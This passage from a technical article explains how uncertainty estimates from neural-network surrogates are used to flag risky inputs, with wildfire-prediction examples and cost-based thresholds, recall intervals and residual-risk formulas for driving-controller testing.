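| Deep ensemble | – | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Variational BNN | – | 0.78 | 0.81 |

For wildfires, the epistemic part was more useful than the learned variance, while the reverse was true for Acrobot. This may be because the models erred for different reasons. The Acrobot networks were too small, so more data would not have helped. The wildfire networks had little fire data, and conditions changed between years and regions. An engineer who does not know which problem dominates has good reason to start with the total uncertainty and then look at its parts separately.

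Kondylatos and colleagues also show how to derive an uncertainty threshold from a required accuracy. For example, the variational BNN reaches an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 85 percent once users set aside the most uncertain 20 percent of predictions. But fires tended to have higher epistemic uncertainty than non-fires, so this also removes a disproportionate number of fires. A person or a better model needs to examine the predictions set aside.

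In one of their maps, the BNN predicted high danger with low uncertainty before a fire that burned about 50,000 hectares on the Greek island of Evia in August 2021. In another, it predicted relatively low danger with high uncertainty before a smaller fire near Madrid in July 2022. The mean alone would have been reassuring in the Madrid case, as with input B. We cannot tell from two chosen examples how often high uncertainty alongside a low predicted danger was a false alarm.

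### Setting the threshold

If the predicted probabilities are well calibrated, the threshold follows from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let a miss cost $M$ and a false alarm cost $F$, and suppose that inspection always prevents the harm. For an input with probability $P$ of a critical outcome, leaving it unflagged has an expected cost of $PM$, and flagging it has an expected cost of $(1-P)F$. Flagging is cheaper when

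$$P>\frac{F}{F+M}$$

A threshold of 0.1 is therefore right if a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm. Grewal and colleagues rated their methods with a score that uses the same ratio. Their $F_3$ score can be written as

$$F_3=\frac{10\,TP}{10\,TP+9\,FN+FP}$$

where $TP$ is the number of failures caught, $FN$ the number missed and $FP$ the number of false alarms. For a crash, a ratio of nine seems far too low. If a miss costs 999 times as much as a false alarm, the threshold falls to 0.001 and the safety margin in the probability rule grows from 1.28 to 3.09 standard deviations. Even then, input A would remain unflagged. It would need a ratio of about 3.5 million.

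None of the models in the driving benchmark is calibrated well enough for such small probabilities to be used directly, so it is safer to choose the threshold by counting mistakes on held-out tests. The table covers the same 10,000 situations, 10 of them critical, under the assumption that a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm.

| Situations flagged | Misses | False alarms | Total cost, in false alarms |
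|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 | 10,000 |
| 90 | 1 | 81 | 1,081 |
| All | 0 | 9,990 | 9,990 |

Flagging 90 situations gives by far the lowest total loss of these options. Catching the last critical case adds 9,909 false alarms, which is worthwhile only if missing that case would be worse than all of those false alarms combined. If the team can make only a fixed number of inspections, it can rank the situations by probability and work down the list.

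When failures are rare, counting how many a rule catches gives only a rough estimate of its recall. If a rule catches nine of ten critical tests, the 95 percent confidence interval for its recall runs from about 55 percent to almost 100 percent. The team should also choose the threshold on one set of tests and measure recall on another.

Recall will also look too high when measured on critical tests that the surrogate selected. Failures from randomly chosen tests, accident reports or a different search method give a less biased estimate.

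### What an unflagged input tells the engineer

Let $\pi$ be the share of all inputs that are critical, $R$ the recall and $f$ the share of inputs that the rule flags. The probability that an unflagged input is critical is then

$$P(\text{critical}\mid\text{no flag})=\frac{(1-R)\,\pi}{1-f}$$

If the rule flags few inputs, the absence of a flag multiplies the risk by roughly $1-R$. In the example with 10 critical cases, a flag raises the risk by a factor of 100, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10. The absence of a flag lowers it by a factor of only about 10, to 1 in 9,910. If the true recall is 55 percent, the absence of a flag lowers the risk to about 1 in 2,200.

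These figures are averages, and missed failures may cluster. Every miss might come from a controller that fails only on wet bends, and the average of 1 in 10,000 would then be far too low for those bends. For a type of failure that appears in neither the training data nor the held-out tests, recall is unknown and may be zero, so the absence of a flag is no evidence of safety.

The only direct way to check the rule is to run tests it would have skipped. To show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 in 10,000 unflagged situations are critical, a team needs to run about 30,000 randomly chosen unflagged tests and find no critical ones. That may be feasible in a fast simulator, but hardly on a proving ground.
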